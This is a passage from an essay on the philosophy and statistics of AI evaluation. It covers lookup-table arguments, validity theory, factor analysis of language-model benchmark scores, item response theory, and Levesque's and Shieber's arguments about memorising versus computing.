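Behavioural evidence can do much to meet the weak demand. Pfungst used only behavioural evidence to discover that Clever Hans was relaying answers, much as Jones relayed moves. But there may be no complete list of processes to rule out. Block imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. He thinks it would arguably not be intelligent, although its processing is complex. He doubts that any interesting kind of processing is common to all the unintelligent systems that could pass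 a Turing test.

### Looking for a map

To meet the strong demand, one has to say what to look for inside a system. A fairly modest proposal comes from Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, which asks whether these models work only by memorisation and lookup or whether they also use representations, meaning internal stand-ins for things. An internal state represents something if it meets four conditions, which are easiest to explain with a street map of Toronto:

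- The map carries information about the streets.
- The driver can use that information to find her way, and not just use the paper to soak up spilled milk.
- Using the information helps her to navigate robustly, so that she can cope with a new starting point or a closed road.
- The map is actually part of what causes her to drive as she does.

A system that relies on a plain lookup table has no such stand-in and cannot answer questions missing from the table. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not give 13 × 12. Some critics therefore suggest that language models retrieve the stored item that best matches the input. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that has learned the French for "cat" and "kitten". It has no entry for "kitty", but the word shares several pairs of letters with "kitten", so the translator correctly answers *chaton*. Yetman counts the stored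 letter patterns as representations, so approximate retrieval is not really a rival explanation.

That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it shows that representation can be far from understanding. With only those two entries, the translator would also turn "kitchen" into *chaton*. Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations amount to understanding.

The harder cases for a tester involve heuristics, which are rules of thumb that work in a limited range of conditions. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. Perhaps she used a map. She might also have tried every possible route, or have a habit of turning right when lost, which happens to work in her neighbourhood. Failure would not have proved that she had no map, since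 roadworks could have blocked the way. Yetman concludes that no behaviour is diagnostic of a representation.

This is convincing for a single trip, but we would learn more from a series of well-chosen trips. If someone closed one of the right turns or moved Maha to another city, her habit would no longer get her where she was going. Behaviour can make some explanations much less likely than others, though it may never settle the matter completely.

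### Three kinds of understanding, each with an inner mark

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a more ambitious proposal about what researchers should find inside a model that understands. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They then distinguish three levels of understanding, from concepts to facts to principles, and say what researchers should find at each level.

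| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Inner mark |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or pictures of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | A feature: a pattern of internal activity that responds to all of them, is strongest only for that thing, and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world | Separate concepts, as in the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco | Learned links between features, or an internal record that the model updates as a situation changes, such as the position in a board game |
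| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule, such as the sums in an addition table | A circuit: a compact part of the network that works out the answer in every case |

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 makes 13. The network first memorised sums, then developed a circuit that in effect turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

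There are only 12,769 such sums, so a phone could store all the answers, and Block's comparison no longer requires an impossible machine. A complete table and the circuit would give the same answer to every question, but on Beckmann and Queloz's account only the circuit embodies a grasp of the principle. A behaviourist can point out that the network was trained on only some of the sums and then got the others right, whereas a table copied from the same examples would have had gaps. That is good evidence against lookup, but only for someone who knows which sums the system was trained on.

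The example also shows that a system can reach even the highest level with few abilities. This network cannot split a restaurant bill or say why its method works, and most people would expect both from someone who understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding "crystallized", because it is fixed when training ends, and distinguish it from the "fluid" ability to discover the principle behind a new kind of problem. The circuit seems to have one part of what people mean by understanding addition, the part that lets it handle new cases.

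Block's Martians are a reason to be careful about denying understanding to a system because it lacks these marks, since a Martian might connect facts in some way that nobody has thought of. Beckmann and Queloz mostly avoid this problem, because they use the marks to give credit to systems that have them.

It is also hard to give one verdict on a whole language model. Beckmann and Queloz describe these models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, from word-for-word memory through crude rules of thumb to circuits like the one for addition. People use rules of thumb too, but they can notice and override them, and they look for a few principles that explain a lot. In a model, a cruder mechanism may outweigh a better one. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that followed the logical form correctly, yet the model was still less likely to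 accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. Finding a good circuit in a model is therefore not enough to explain its test score, because other mechanisms may have produced the answers.

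## The view that a score is evidence in need of an argument

A tester who holds the validity-argument view starts with the claim that someone wants to make from a score, works out what else would have to be true for the claim to follow, and looks for evidence of each. She does not have to settle what understanding is before she looks at the score.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) gave an early statement of the problem in AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compared it to two famous benchmarks, ImageNet (a huge collection of labelled photographs) and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation,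 a set of language tasks). Researchers treated high scores on these benchmarks as progress towards seeing or understanding language in general, but the tasks looked like "samples of convenience", based on whatever data the designers could easily get rather than on a theory of the ability.

Shared tests originally had narrower aims. Speech recognition and machine translation researchers adopted them in the 1980s to find out which program transcribed or translated best, and scores measured this fairly directly. Problems arose when people applied the same method to abilities without clear boundaries.

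Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure a general ability, partly because every dataset is finite. That seems too strong. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it is decent evidence of how someone will drive on others, because examiners choose manoeuvres that matter and know roughly how people who pass go on to drive. The complaint that designers chose the tasks arbitrarily is much harder to answer.

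### Three theories of validity

Psychologists have three main theories of what makes a test valid, and each would require something different of a benchmark for reasoning. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares them in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026).

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of expected relations among constructs and test results. They illustrate this with temperature. People first judged heat by touch, then noticed that mercury expanded when things felt hotter. Observers agreed on the mercury readings, which led to neater laws about melting points and gas pressure than touch did. Later, a theory of moving molecules explained why mercury expanded. If a thermometer reading now conflicts with touch, we trust the thermometer, although people first took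 thermometers seriously because the readings matched touch. Psychologists can likewise validate a test without a perfect standard to compare it with.

On this theory, the designers of a reasoning benchmark would have to state what reasoning should and should not correlate with, and then show that the scores of many models fit. They would also have to make this network of expected relations public. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not.

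Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the construct to the conclusions people draw from test scores. On their theory, validation applies to an interpretation of the scores, so a test may be valid for one interpretation but not for another. A reasoning benchmark would need an argument leading from the answers to the claim it is used to support, with evidence for each step. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the scores as part of validity, which critics think makes the concept too broad to be useful.

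Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a simpler theory in 2004, in which a test is valid for an ability if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the mercury expand. A reasoning benchmark would meet it only if the models reason and some score higher because they reason better.

### Matching the theories to the two views

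Borsboom's causal theory fits the inner-process view. Block's lookup machine would get every question right, but a stored list would cause its answers, so its score would not be a valid measure of reasoning. Searle could also accept the causal theory but would add that nothing a program does could be the right kind of cause.

The behavioural view fits best with the network theory. Cronbach and Meehl allow a construct to be just a summary of a cluster of behaviours, including some that nobody has observed yet. That is close to Ryle's account of brittleness and to Block's definition of intelligence as a capacity. The lookup machine would fit a network made only of relations between behaviours, since it would do well on everything that a good reasoner does well on. But the network theory doesn't require behaviourism. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching how people work through a test.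 If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, for example, their low scores don't necessarily show that they are weak at mathematics.

Messick's and Kane's theory is the validity-argument view. Behaviourists and their opponents can both use it and agree about most of the argument. They will disagree about what evidence is needed for the last step, the inference from what a system can do to the ability behind it.

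### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben argues that the network theory is currently the best theory for language models. He thinks the causal theory requires too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Research on the inner workings of models has found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal theory could conclude that we should stop attributing abilities to models. Freiesleben replies that attributing abilities helps us describe and predict what models do, whether or not the abilities are real things inside them.

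Freiesleben objects that Messick's and Kane's theory gives little help in saying what reasoning is. But Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network. The two theories are therefore less opposed than they look, and Freiesleben's proposal could serve as the last step of a Kane-style argument.

For the network, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported hierarchy of human mental abilities. Narrow tasks, such as solving syllogisms or continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, are above them, and a single general factor at the top accounts for the correlations among these abilities. A benchmark designer would write a test for each reasoning task and check that independently made tests of the same task agree. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the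 task scores. It should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.

Borsboom doubts that relations of this kind can determine what many psychological terms mean. Freiesleben answers that psychologists have had to use sparse networks because it is hard to give the same people hundreds of tests, but it is easy to give a model that many. That removes one obstacle, but psychologists' record with the method is discouraging. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

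A deeper objection, also Borsboom's, is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben agrees that they do not establish a cause. But if an ability causes the scores, it should produce the expected correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary condition. Even if no such cause exists, he thinks a good fit gives us some justification for using the human word. This last step is risky, given his own warning that people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect of it whatever they expect of a person who reasons.

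The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is also about humans. Kearns argues that we can't transfer it to language models without distorting it, and he describes a failed attempt by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who sorted the tests on a public leaderboard into the theory's categories but could not get an acceptable fit to the scores of 591 models. Freiesleben allows that the right network for models may be different, but when theory and data conflict, he would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is sensible while benchmarks are this poor, but someone who always blamed the benchmark could keep a human theory of reasoning no matter how models behaved.

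### From 95 percent to "it can reason"

Suppose a model gets 95 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and its developer announces that the model can reason mathematically. We can follow Kane and split the developer's reasoning into four inferences.

The first goes from the model's answers to its score. It fails if the answer key contains mistakes, or if the scoring program marks a correct answer wrong because of its format. It also fails if two teams compare results from tests run under different conditions. Cobbe and colleagues, for instance, gave their models a calculator, and Bean and colleagues recommend building such help into the benchmark so that every model gets it.

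The next step is to generalise from these problems to all the grade-school problems that the designers could have used. If they had drawn 1,000 problems at random, a score of 95 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000)). That margin accounts only for chance in the draw, not for the possibility that the designers favoured one style of problem or that the model met the questions in training. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, and think contamination is the likely reason.

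The developer then has to argue from grade-school problems to other tasks that call for mathematical reasoning, such as checking an invoice or filling in a tax form. The best evidence for this step would be that models with higher GSM8K scores also make fewer mistakes on tax forms. Cronbach and Meehl mention a useful check from education. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and their schoolwork improves too, the test may well be measuring intellectual ability, but if only the scores go up, it is a poor measure. Developers coach their models constantly, so we can check whether the models also get better at other tasks when their scores rise.

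Only the final inference is about the ability itself. Even if the model does well on every task we try, something else might explain its success, such as good reading comprehension combined with a large stock of familiar solution patterns. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem demands, to see whether the model's errors increase with one or the other. Theories of validity differ on this inference. Cronbach and Meehl would look at the pattern of correlations with other tests, while Borsboom would want to know what in the model produced the answers.

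Every inference has to hold, so strong evidence for one can't compensate for the failure of another. Proof that a circuit inside the model does arithmetic properly wouldn't help if the answer key were wrong. But a developer who claims only that the model can solve grade-school word problems needs only the first two inferences.

### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues studied how much of this support designers provide. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

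The weakest area was the inference from the test items to the population of possible items. In 12.3 percent of cases the designers relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0 percent they did so in part. Only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest usually could not tell whether a small lead was more than luck. Nearly half of the definitions were contested, but this is not always the designers' fault. Harmlessness, for example, has no agreed definition, and stating a contested definition is better than giving none.

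The 53 percent figure for papers that offered some evidence of validity is probably generous. The reviewers accepted as evidence designers' suggestions that their tasks captured users' intentions better, and only 35.2 percent of papers compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities. The percentages are also rough, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, no plausible correction would raise the 16 percent figure to a majority.

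### How to compute convergent and discriminant evidence

To see how one benchmark relates to others, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.

The usual way to summarise such a table is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could have produced the correlations. In its simplest version there is only one:

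score = item mean + loading × ability + error

The item mean is the average score on that test, and the loading is how much scores rise per unit of ability. Each model has a single ability value for all tests. The error covers anything specific to one model on one test, such as trouble with the answer format. If the average score is 60, the loading is 15, and a model is one unit above average in ability but loses 3 points to formatting problems, it scores 60 + 15 − 3 = 72. *AI Cartography* (2026) points out that this formula assumes all the benchmarks in effect measure the same thing.

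Researchers don't observe the abilities or the loadings directly, but they can estimate both from the correlations. When scores are on a common scale and the errors are unrelated, the formula implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72, whatever the tests are about.

Now suppose there are two abilities, one for mathematics and one for history, which correlate at 0.5, and every test has a loading of 0.9 on its own ability. Two mathematics tests will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but a mathematics test and a history test will correlate at only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.4. The gap between these two correlations is the discriminant evidence. If the abilities correlated at 0.95, the correlation between the mathematics and history tests would be 0.77, which would be hard to tell from 0.81 without testing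 many models.

The same calculation can put limits on how valid a test is, though few benchmarks come with such an estimate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with creative performance in a laboratory, about 36 percent (0.60 squared) probably reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity would then lie between 36 and 84 percent.

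### Why every test correlates with every other

When researchers apply these methods to language models, one factor usually dominates. Besides Kearns's thesis, recent analyses include Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
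|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that tests share |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of the variation that tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation |

In people, according to Krakauer, the equivalent figure is typically 40 to 60 percent of all variation. The higher figure for language models could have more mundane explanations than a general intelligence even more unified than ours. The formula can't rule these out, because "ability" in it stands for anything that raises all the scores together.

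Model size is an obvious possible cause of correlations between test scores. If two tests each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.64, and not at all among models of the same size. Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has learned more of that text may do better at history, law and programming even if it handles each in a different way. Krakauer adds that developers design every model to improve on the last, and tune it with the known benchmarks in mind. Early models therefore do badly across the benchmarks and later ones do well. Psychologists rarely face this problem to the same degree, because people are not developed in successive versions.

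Kearns tested whether model size explains the agreement between tests. He used open models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which language models once did poorly. The tasks range from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, with a high of 0.93 for two tasks about recalling details from lists. When he removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tests, but far from all of it.

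He then fitted a more elaborate statistical model, in which size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve from guessing to a ceiling. The dominant factor split into three main factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning with some feel for meaning, and the third as reasoning over many steps. He concludes that the single general factor was an artefact of size.

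His own comparisons do not quite support this. The factor also split into nearly the same shares (41, 37 and 14 percent) in a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, so the curve seems to have caused the split. His full model also predicted performance on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The thesis does show that the number of abilities an analyst finds can depend on the shape of the curve she assumes, which is a good reason not to treat the factors as discoveries about what models have inside them.

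Zhu followed up this work with frontier models from a leaderboard snapshot of July 2026. Developers mostly do not publish these models' sizes, so he used release date instead. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with only 96 complete rows the drop could be due to chance.

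Zhu mainly asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work, such as GDPval, measure anything separate from general test-taking. They did not form a separate factor under the rule he had fixed in advance. But when he hid one of these benchmarks and predicted its scores from the others, three factors did better than a single average, explaining 81 percent of the variation instead of 77. This advantage held for the prediction methods that fitted best and reversed for others. It also appeared for most of the academic benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that professional work in particular is distinct. Still, one factor can dominate without a single number containing all the useful information.

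Kearns hopes that many flawed benchmarks can together give a reliable estimate of an ability, as many noisy survey questions do. This works for flaws that differ from test to test, such as odd wording in one and a strict answer format in another, because they tend to cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove an influence that pushes all the scores in the same direction. If a developer has trained a model on the questions from ten mathematics benchmarks, all ten scores will make it look excellent at mathematics.

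### BenchMIRT and individual questions

An average score can also hide differences between the questions inside a benchmark. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute known as Ai2, released a method for examining them one at a time. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* relies on item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of each question together. In the common version that Kearns adapts, the chance of a right answer is

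c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with five options, c is 0.2, so a model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. BenchMIRT uses a version with several abilities, so that a question can depend more on one than on another.

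Ai2 fitted the program to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. The program had no labels showing which benchmark was which, but it found two main dimensions that matched reasoning and safety. Repeated runs gave the same two. This is better discriminant evidence than most benchmarks have, and it shows that language models' scores don't always reduce to one factor. Presumably safety forms a separate dimension because larger or newer models aren't automatically more likely to refuse harmful requests.

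In the question-level results, BBQ, the test of social bias, followed reasoning much more closely than it followed safety, which agrees with what Desai and colleagues found from model rankings. WildJailbreak combines harmful requests with innocent ones that a model should not refuse. The harmful ones followed safety but the innocent ones followed reasoning, so a single average mixes the two. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and gives models higher scores for not supplying it. Better reasoners scored worse on it, so a high score may mean that a model didn't know the answers rather than that it was cautious.

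The choice of benchmarks limits what the method can find. With six reasoning tests and ten safety tests, one would expect it to find reasoning and safety as dimensions, and Ai2 acknowledges that another selection could produce others. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, question whether the standard statistical tools suit AI data. Psychologists developed these tools for human testing, while AI data usually have fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that bunch together. BenchMIRT, with 100 models and 34,000 questions, is a clear example. The ordinary average was slightly better at predicting which models will do best on further questions.

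### A factor across models is not a mechanism inside one

Even a stable factor with a sensible name may not correspond to anything that happens in a single model. Towns with more dentists also tend to have more bakeries and schools, and one factor, population, would explain most of the variation, even though different people do the dentistry, baking and teaching in each town. Similarly, a factor called reasoning could describe how models differ even if each model handled logic puzzles, algebra and programming by separate means.

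Factor analysis also detects only differences between models. If every model in the sample could parse English equally well, that ability would not appear as a factor, although all the answers would depend on it. The results can also change with the sample. Krakauer found that the largest component explained 92 percent of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released after September 2024, when developers had begun to build models specialised for reasoning. These samples are too small to prove much. But a figure of this kind can change as new models are sampled, even though the older models stay the same, so it describes a population of models.

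*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models but calls the analogy with human test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". Cronbach and Meehl similarly warned in 1955 that anyone who regards factors as real dimensions of the mind takes on a substantial burden of proof. They were content to treat factors as a convenient frame of reference.

On the network theory, that may be enough, because predicting new scores justifies including a factor in the network. On Borsboom's theory it is not, because a factor can summarise differences between models without having caused any model's answers. Two models could have the same reasoning factor score, one because it works the problems out and the other because it has memorised thousands of similar ones. To tell them apart, a tester needs problems on which working out the answer and remembering similar problems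 lead to different answers, or a way to examine the computation itself.

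## Whether a test can be passed without the ability

Block's lookup machine only has to be imaginable to refute a claim about what intelligence is, but a tester worries about whether anyone could build a machine that passes her test without the ability. That depends on how many questions she might have asked and how she chose the ones she did ask.

### The Summation Room

Searle says he could memorise the rulebook in his Chinese room and still not understand Chinese. The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) replied in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* that this depends on the book. If it were an illustrated manual for translating Chinese into English and back, anyone who memorised it would have learned Chinese as a second language. Searle needs a book that would let him give the right replies without learning Chinese. Nobody knows what a full rulebook for Chinese would look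 like, so Levesque asks whether such a book could exist for addition.

In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who cannot add is given a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the total. He uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, one for every possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for every possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. He follows the numbers to the right entry and copies out the answer. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding, even if he has memorised the whole book.

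But Book A would need 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so every atom would have to store 10^100 answers. A shorter book would not help, because with 10^20 entries, about the most anyone could store at the time, the chance of finding a random list in it would be 1 in 10^180.

Book B is a pamphlet that gives the same totals. It contains four procedures, each of which relies on the one before:

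- PROC1 looks up two digits in a 10 × 10 table and returns the two-digit number where the row and column meet.
- PROC2 uses PROC1 to combine a single digit with a three-digit number.
- PROC3 uses PROC2 to work down a column of twenty digits, keeping a running total.
- PROC4 uses PROC3 on each column from right to left, writing down the last digit of each result and carrying the rest.

The pamphlet doesn't have to mention addition. Given 7 and 158, for example, the person following PROC2 looks up 7 and 8, which gives 15. He keeps the 5 and looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, which gives 06. He keeps the 6, looks up the 0 with the remaining 1, and ends with 165.

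Levesque holds that whoever memorises this pamphlet has learned to add, because he breaks the numbers into parts, works on each part and combines the results, as children learn to do at school. He still looks up the results for single digits, but most people also know 8 × 7 by heart. Strictly speaking, he can only add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says we extend him a "courtesy" in saying he can add, because about one more page would let him handle any list, whereas no extra page could make Book A work for any list.

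The person may not realise that he is adding. Levesque compares him to Bob, who knows how to speak Alice's first language, French, but doesn't know that it is her first language.

### Other ways to cheat at addition

Levesque then looks for other ways to get the totals without adding. He rules out calculators and phone calls, since the answer would come from somewhere else, but allows memory aids, even very large ones. Book C relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10^20 entries, which is barely feasible. The person feeds in the numbers one at a time along with the running total, and follows extra instructions for carrying.

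Levesque counts this as addition, though it may look like cheating. Schoolchildren add in base 10 using a table of single digits, and Book C in effect adds in base ten billion using a bigger table. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single lookup would be enough, and someone who had memorised everything in the device would still not know how to add. "Size matters", as Levesque puts it, because only the longer task forces the person to combine stored answers.

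He concludes that once a task is too big for memory, the only way to do it is to take the numbers apart and work on the pieces. Any procedure that does this without outside help, and that works or could easily be made to work for any list, is addition, however odd it looks. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a much faster way of multiplying long numbers that is quite unlike the school method, but nobody denies that it is multiplication.

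This is convincing for addition, where every list has exactly one right total and Levesque requires the right total for all 10^200 lists. His further claim that conversation must be even harder to fake, because it is so much more complex, is less certain. A judge will accept many different replies to the same remark, so a method that is only roughly right has a better chance of passing. Searle could also say that the person with Book B proves his point, since that person gets every total right without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. Levesque's argument shows that the person has a skill, but leaves open whether the skill amounts to understanding addition.

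Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns a similar idea into a definition. A system memorises if its description must grow as it covers more cases, and it knows if a fixed description covers a range of cases that grows without limit. A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long, so Choi says it computes sums but does not know addition. A short program that adds numbers of any length does know it. The two would give identical answers to every sum that fits the circuit, so a tester who used only such sums could not tell them apart.

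### Block's objection to himself

Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He estimated that an hour of typing allows for 10^1500 meaningful strings. His argument does not require the machine to be buildable, but he suggested ways to shrink it. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine would not need to be perfect, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A fairly small stock of conversations combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. He admitted that these reductions only postpone the point at which the list becomes impossibly large.

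A more principled version of the objection starts from a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert exponential explosion. In such an explosion, each extra step multiplies the resources needed, so if one step multiplies them by ten, three steps multiply them by a thousand. Dennett therefore favoured an amendment requiring a system to respond sensibly "in a way that averts exponential explosion of search".

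Block thinks the word "averts" creates a dilemma. If it means postponing the explosion until the test is over, an efficient version of his machine might count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion however long the conversation runs, humans might not count, because our own methods could also lead to an explosion and work only for conversations of ordinary length. He also calls the amendment ad hoc, since someone may find another counterexample that requires another exception.

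Shieber thinks a small repair is enough. Block's machine can search its tree of replies quickly, but the storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber therefore requires a capacity to respond sensibly without that much storage. He says this requirement is not ad hoc, because it is a precise way of forbidding memorisation. He also argues that a tester can establish both the capacity and the limit on storage from behaviour alone.

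### A pass as a statistical proof

Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. Suppose someone claims that two complicated networks of dots and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. The examiner cannot work this out herself. She secretly picks one network at random, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks him which one she started from. If the networks differ, he can always tell. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore leave her very little reason to doubt him, though they are not a proof in the ordinary sense.

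A tester can similarly use random questions to find out whether a system has a general capacity. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 darts hit red, the patch almost certainly covers more than half of the board.

To put a number on this, suppose that a system is right on at most half of all possible inputs, and that the tester draws k inputs at random. The system should get at least k/2 of them wrong on average. To get more than three quarters right, it would have to get fewer than k/4 wrong, which is half the expected number or less. A standard result called the Chernoff bound covers such cases. If independent errors occur μ times on average, the chance of seeing fewer than (1 − δ)μ of them is below e^(−μδ²/2). The least favourable case for the tester is a system that is right on exactly half of the inputs, so μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2,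 and

chance of a lucky pass < e^(−(k/2) × (1/4) / 2) = e^(−k/16)

| Random items (k) | Upper limit on the chance of a lucky pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 |

Shieber's paper gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 items, which does not follow from his formula. The error is harmless because the bound is very cautious. On 100 items, a system that is right half the time has an exact chance of passing of about 1 in 11 million.

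Being right half the time is a low standard, but the tester can set a higher one. If she wants to show that a system is right on more than 90 percent of inputs, she can require a score above 95 percent on k items. By the same reasoning, a system that falls short of the standard would score that high with probability at most e^(−k/80). With 1,000 items, that is less than 1 in 268,000. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for high scores on a large benchmark.

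### How long stored answers could last

The same sampling argument limits what a system could have memorised. Unless its builders know the questions in advance, the machine has to store responses to a large share of everything the tester might say, and the storage needed grows exponentially with the length of the test. When the builders do know the questions, it grows only in proportion to the number of questions.

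Shieber calculates how long a conversation can get before it becomes physically impossible for a machine to store a prepared reply for every possibility. He assumes that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of possible conversations. He also generously assumes that the universe can hold 10^200 bits. The machine would then run out of storage after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even with 10^1200 bits, it would run out after about 800 words, or four minutes.

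Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that a machine the size of a head could store any amount of information. Shieber replies that the holographic principle, a result from quantum gravity, limits the information a region can hold according to its surface area, no matter how finely its matter can be divided.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. A memory the size of the universe could hold enough replies for 36.6 seconds of conversation, but it would be useless because a reply stored at the far end would take billions of years to arrive. If the machine must be able to fetch its replies before the test ends, the limit drops to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could manage 5.6 seconds. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of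 intelligence* (2015), Shieber rounds the limit to "no more than a few seconds" and says a test that short is not a Turing test.

The same calculation shows that LLaMa-3.1-405B, which took part in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, could not have looked up each reply in a complete table during a five-minute chat. If each of its 405 billion parameters takes up 16 bits, the model occupies about 6.5 trillion bits. A complete table of that size would cover about 43 characters, or less than three seconds of talk.

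The lookup table is absurdly inefficient, and someone who doubts that computers can think might cite this as a reason. Scott Aaronson observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the inefficiency counts against computers in general only if every program that could pass the test would be exponentially inefficient too. Language models that keep up a sensible conversation for an hour are strong evidence that programs can be much more efficient than the table.

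### Random questions from which space?

Shieber's bound holds only if the tester draws her questions independently and at random from the whole space her claim covers. Such a draw is hard to define for conversation. Most strings of letters are gibberish, so if she drew from all of them equally, a program that always typed "Sorry, I can't make sense of that" would give a sensible reply almost every time. She has to decide which remarks to include and how often each should come up, and the bound then applies to the space she has chosen.

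A judge in a Turing test follows up on weak answers instead of choosing questions at random, and Shieber notes that this can in theory expose an impostor with far fewer questions. But a judge can also make the test easier by keeping to topics she knows the programmers have prepared. The conversation will then impress everyone else but prove nothing. Shieber calls this the "cooked demo", and says that the only way to be sure a demonstration is not cooked is to ask the questions yourself. The system must also be cut off from outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program, needing almost no storage, that passes two simultaneous Turing tests by relaying each judge's messages to the other.

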